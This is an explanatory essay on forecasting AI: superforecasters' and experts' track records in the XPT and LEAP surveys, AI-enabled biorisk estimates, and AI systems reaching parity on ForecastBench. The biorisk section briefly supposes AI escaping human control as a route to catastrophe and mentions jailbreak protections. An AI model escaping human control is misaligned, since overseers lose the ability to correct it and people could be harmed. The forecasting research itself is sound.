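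When he made his guess about AI, some of the answers were already becoming clear. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) had compared the XPT forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. If a group's forecasts are well calibrated, results should exceed its 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%, so both groups looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so.

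By mid-2025, 38 XPT questions had known answers, covering AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| Measure of AI progress | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
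| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off on every measure. Even the experts put the odds against the Olympiad result at more than ten to one.

On the full set of questions, however, the groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

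Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

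The overall results were mixed partly because superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

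Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may have been enthusiastic about their own technology, as specialists often are, and lucky that AI moved quickly. Four measures of AI progress are too few to tell which explanation is right.

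Karger's forecast held up well. The overall result was muddled, and the experts did better on AI.

### From the pace of AI to the risk of extinction

On each of the four AI measures, experts gave the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave it. This favours the experts' view of AI's pace over the superforecasters' expectation of slower progress, but much less strongly than the ratio of about 65 to 1 produced by multiplying the four ratios together. That calculation assumes the results were independent, and they were far from independent because general improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

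Not every set of forecasts shows a miss of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close to the results on four benchmarks of research engineering, mathematics, computer use and software. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth benchmark, which tests cybersecurity skills.

Inferring a risk of extinction from the pace of AI progress takes further assumptions. To move from 0.38% to 3% on this evidence alone, a superforecaster would have to think such fast progress about eight times as likely if AI goes on to cause extinction as if it does not. Forecasters can't get that ratio from scores on mathematics problems. Someone could accept that AI is advancing quickly and still believe that people will control it, or that killing everyone is extremely hard.

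The superforecasters could still reasonably raise their estimates somewhat. The sceptics in the 2023 study expected most of the danger from AI to come after 2100. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than they thought, some of that danger may come this century. The size of the increase depends on how much of their scepticism was about timing, which benchmarks can't measure. Even if the superforecasters should raise their estimates, the experts' 3% could still be wrong.

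The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate participants held different views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had also expected this, because people who disagreed about 2100 had made similar short-run forecasts. Only 38 questions were scored, so luck also affected individual results and made any real correlation harder to detect. The result gives no reason to favour either side on risk, but it does not show that accuracy is irrelevant to the subject.

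### What 2030 can add

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligent machines, will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that more likely.

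Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI system, US spending on computer research, labour force participation in richer countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The economic questions may be more useful than exam scores, because Karger thinks the main disagreement is about how quickly AI changes the economy and how well people manage it, and exam scores measure neither. Participants also made forecasts for 2030 about global temperatures, public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. With these answers, FRI can test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have distinctive views on existential risk.

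### A risk on which the groups agreed

In July 2025, Karger, Tetlock and others at FRI published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study of the nearer-term risk that AI could help someone cause an epidemic. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

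In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance, rising to 1.5% if AI could, by early 2026, match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The paper describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI gains the capability must think AI has at most a one-in-five chance of gaining it in time. Once AI had gained it, the experts' conditional forecast implied a risk about five times their original estimate. This inference is rough because both figures are group medians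 and people may not react to an event as they said they would.

The specialists and the superforecasters made much the same mistake about timing here, unlike on the XPT's AI questions. The specialists' field was biology, though, and they did not necessarily follow AI closely.

Participants also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In another scenario, where AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety restrictions) and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

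In a smaller exercise, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the risk estimates in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The two groups' medians were again close, although everyone was very uncertain.

Superforecasters don't dismiss every AI risk that worries specialists, since they accepted that AI could raise the risk of an epidemic several-fold. That fits the 2023 study, in which the sceptics were at least as worried as the concerned group that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human wellbeing. An epidemic in 2028 is easier to forecast than extinction by 2100 because it is only a few years away, past epidemics offer some guide to its likelihood, and it does not require AI to escape human control. The wider disagreement may come from steps that the epidemic question leaves out, such as this loss of control.

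The two studies also drew on different kinds of experts. The biological study recruited from leading university laboratories, a biological engineering consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks, while many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. FRI might have found less agreement about epidemics if it had asked the XPT's AI experts the same questions.

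## Where the two groups stand in 2026

FRI's next large survey, LEAP, used a broader group of experts than the XPT. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), including Karger, introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It collects forecasts from 339 experts about once a month. According to FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, all of whom FRI plans to follow for three years.

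The second wave had 277 experts: 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. LEAP's panel is much larger than the XPT's group of about 30 AI experts and depends much less on any one community, although FRI still chooses whom to invite. The same people answer repeatedly, so FRI can tell whether a median has moved because people changed their minds or because some of them left.

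In an early question, FRI asked panelists to predict how the panel would later classify the state of AI, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a scenario's probability differs from the share of the panel expected to choose it, even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 70% of the panel to judge correctly whether it happened. She should predict that 42% of the panel will report rapid progress (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30%). FRI corrected its wording but maintained that the error did not change the main findings.

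On most questions in the first four waves, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts. Where they differed, experts usually expected more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. For example, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 86. That difference could easily be due to chance.

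Drug discovery was an exception. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs and their derivatives to account for 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

### Progress faster than both groups expected

AI progress soon outpaced several of these forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, which means the model had solved five.

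The miss in mathematics was more striking. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. Some panelists doubted that current AI had the necessary creativity. Others cited a claim by the head of DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

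In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some panelists had thought the prize rules ruled out an early date, because at least two years must pass between publication and an award. But AI had done the mathematics within 15 months of the survey. Superforecasters and experts had given similar odds, so the outcome doesn't favour either group.

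Both groups' forecasts of AI progress on software also seem to have been too slow. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May. In that wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037.

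The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours, and the experts' was 3.4. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success on a newer set of tasks, so it doesn't show that AI can complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. But if the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from its May level, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026.

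By then, superforecasters had changed their minds more than experts had. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The difference between the groups roughly halved, though 74% of individuals moved by no more than one level.

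Superforecasters and experts no longer seem to disagree much about how fast AI will improve. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, which both groups give an 80% chance, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. FRI's definition requires an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at most of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the XPT, which used a different definition and different experts, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'.

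### Catastrophe after slow or rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe, with the same threshold as in the XPT, and wanted separate estimates under different scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

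| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2100, the XPT's AI experts gave 12% and its superforecasters about 2%, with no condition on the pace of progress. LEAP's experts are therefore about as worried in the slow-progress scenario as the superforecasters were in 2022, and even in the rapid-progress scenario they are slightly less worried than the XPT's experts were. If every panelist thinks rapid progress is the most dangerous scenario, no one's overall estimate can exceed their estimate for that scenario. The overall median for LEAP's experts then can't be above 10%, and it is probably well below.

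The simpler explanation for the lower figures is that different experts were asked, though experts may have become less worried since 2022. The figures support the complaint that the XPT's AI experts were more worried than AI experts in general.

FRI's written summary doesn't include the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe, so readers can't tell from it whether the gap between the groups has narrowed. Even with those estimates, the comparison with 2022 would be rough, because different people took part and the questions were conditional.

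The conditional questions do help separate two sources of disagreement. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability p and thinks slow progress is the only alternative. If her estimates of catastrophe are R after rapid progress and S after slow progress, her overall estimate is

r = p·R + (1 − p)·S.

Two people can disagree about r because they expect different progress (p) or because they expect the same AI to have different effects (R and S). With the experts' medians of 10% for R and 2% for S, someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance would estimate r at 6%, and someone who gives it a 10% chance would estimate 2.8%. This large disagreement about progress makes one estimate about twice the other, while the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of between five and six on catastrophe. Since LEAP's two groups now have similar expectations about progress, any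 large gap that remains probably comes from what they think powerful AI would do.

The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. They disagreed about whether the harm could grow to kill a tenth of humanity, and some thought that earlier disasters would lead governments to step in first. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

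LEAP's experts also expect less economic upheaval than the XPT's did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of LEAP's tenth wave. The median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The experts saw only a one in ten chance that growth would reach 10%. The XPT's AI experts had answered a different question, giving about a 25% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in some year this century.

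### ForecastBench and the superforecasters' record

The main reason to trust superforecasters about AI is their record on short-run questions, and AI systems are now close to matching that record. Karger, Tetlock and five colleagues designed ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or predict one-off events.

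The human side of the comparison comes from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains the adjustment for market questions. If a forecaster gives question i the probability pᵢ, the market price implies mᵢ, and the outcome is oᵢ, the adjusted score is the average of

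(pᵢ − oᵢ)² − (mᵢ − oᵢ)².

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score on a question minus the market's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 resolved market questions from the 2024 round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

FRI had extrapolated that AI would reach overall parity with superforecasters around November 2026, but LEAP's panel expected it to take longer. In the fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat ForecastBench's human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that some superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little. One respondent noted that if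 enough systems entered, one would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI's test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p = 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side. FRI warned that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time.

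### Objections to the parity result

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* puts more weight on the age of the human baseline. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism is specific. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, also require little of the judgment they are meant to test.

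The company also asks whether AI systems are forecasting at all or mostly copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus found that FRI's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored roughly 70.9.

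Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. This is harder than beating the price in the prompt, because ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. About a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard scored higher than Dominus estimated an entry would by copying the older price.

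The superforecasters saw market prices too, so the objection applies to them as well as to AI. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to clearly beating the market. Both passed the test before the correction, with p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers the uncorrected results informative because FRI and Good Judgment had highlighted these two entries beforehand.

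FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until its results are out, a better test against current human forecasters comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of the site's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

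Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in August, while the summer contest was still running. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

The Metaculus results resolve much of Good Judgment's objection to an old baseline. On short-run questions, the best AI systems are now close to the best humans, although Metaculus's professionals are not the same people as FRI's superforecasters.

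### From short-run parity to 2100

Parity on these questions does not show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk. An AI system's short-run accuracy, like a superforecaster's, may not carry over to 2100. If a system with a superforecaster's record put the risk at 5%, that record would be no reason to prefer its figure to the superforecasters'. AI systems would also lack much of the help on long-run questions that they get on ForecastBench. There are no past human extinctions to count, and a market on extinction could never pay the people who bet that it would happen.

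How quickly AI caught up is relevant to the dispute, because the superforecasters and experts who expected AI to beat the baseline in 2028 or 2030 probably underestimated progress again. This time the superforecasters were closer. But forecasting skill is another measure of what AI can do, and the groups no longer seem to disagree mainly about that.

AI forecasters may be more useful for studying that disagreement than for settling it. FRI's 2023 study asked about cruxes one at a time, whereas AI systems could produce forecasts for many combinations of them. That would require good conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of one event if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote after conversations with FRI staff, lists these among the kinds of question on which AI's skill remains uncertain. Conditional forecasts are also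 hard to check, because nobody can score them if the condition is never met.
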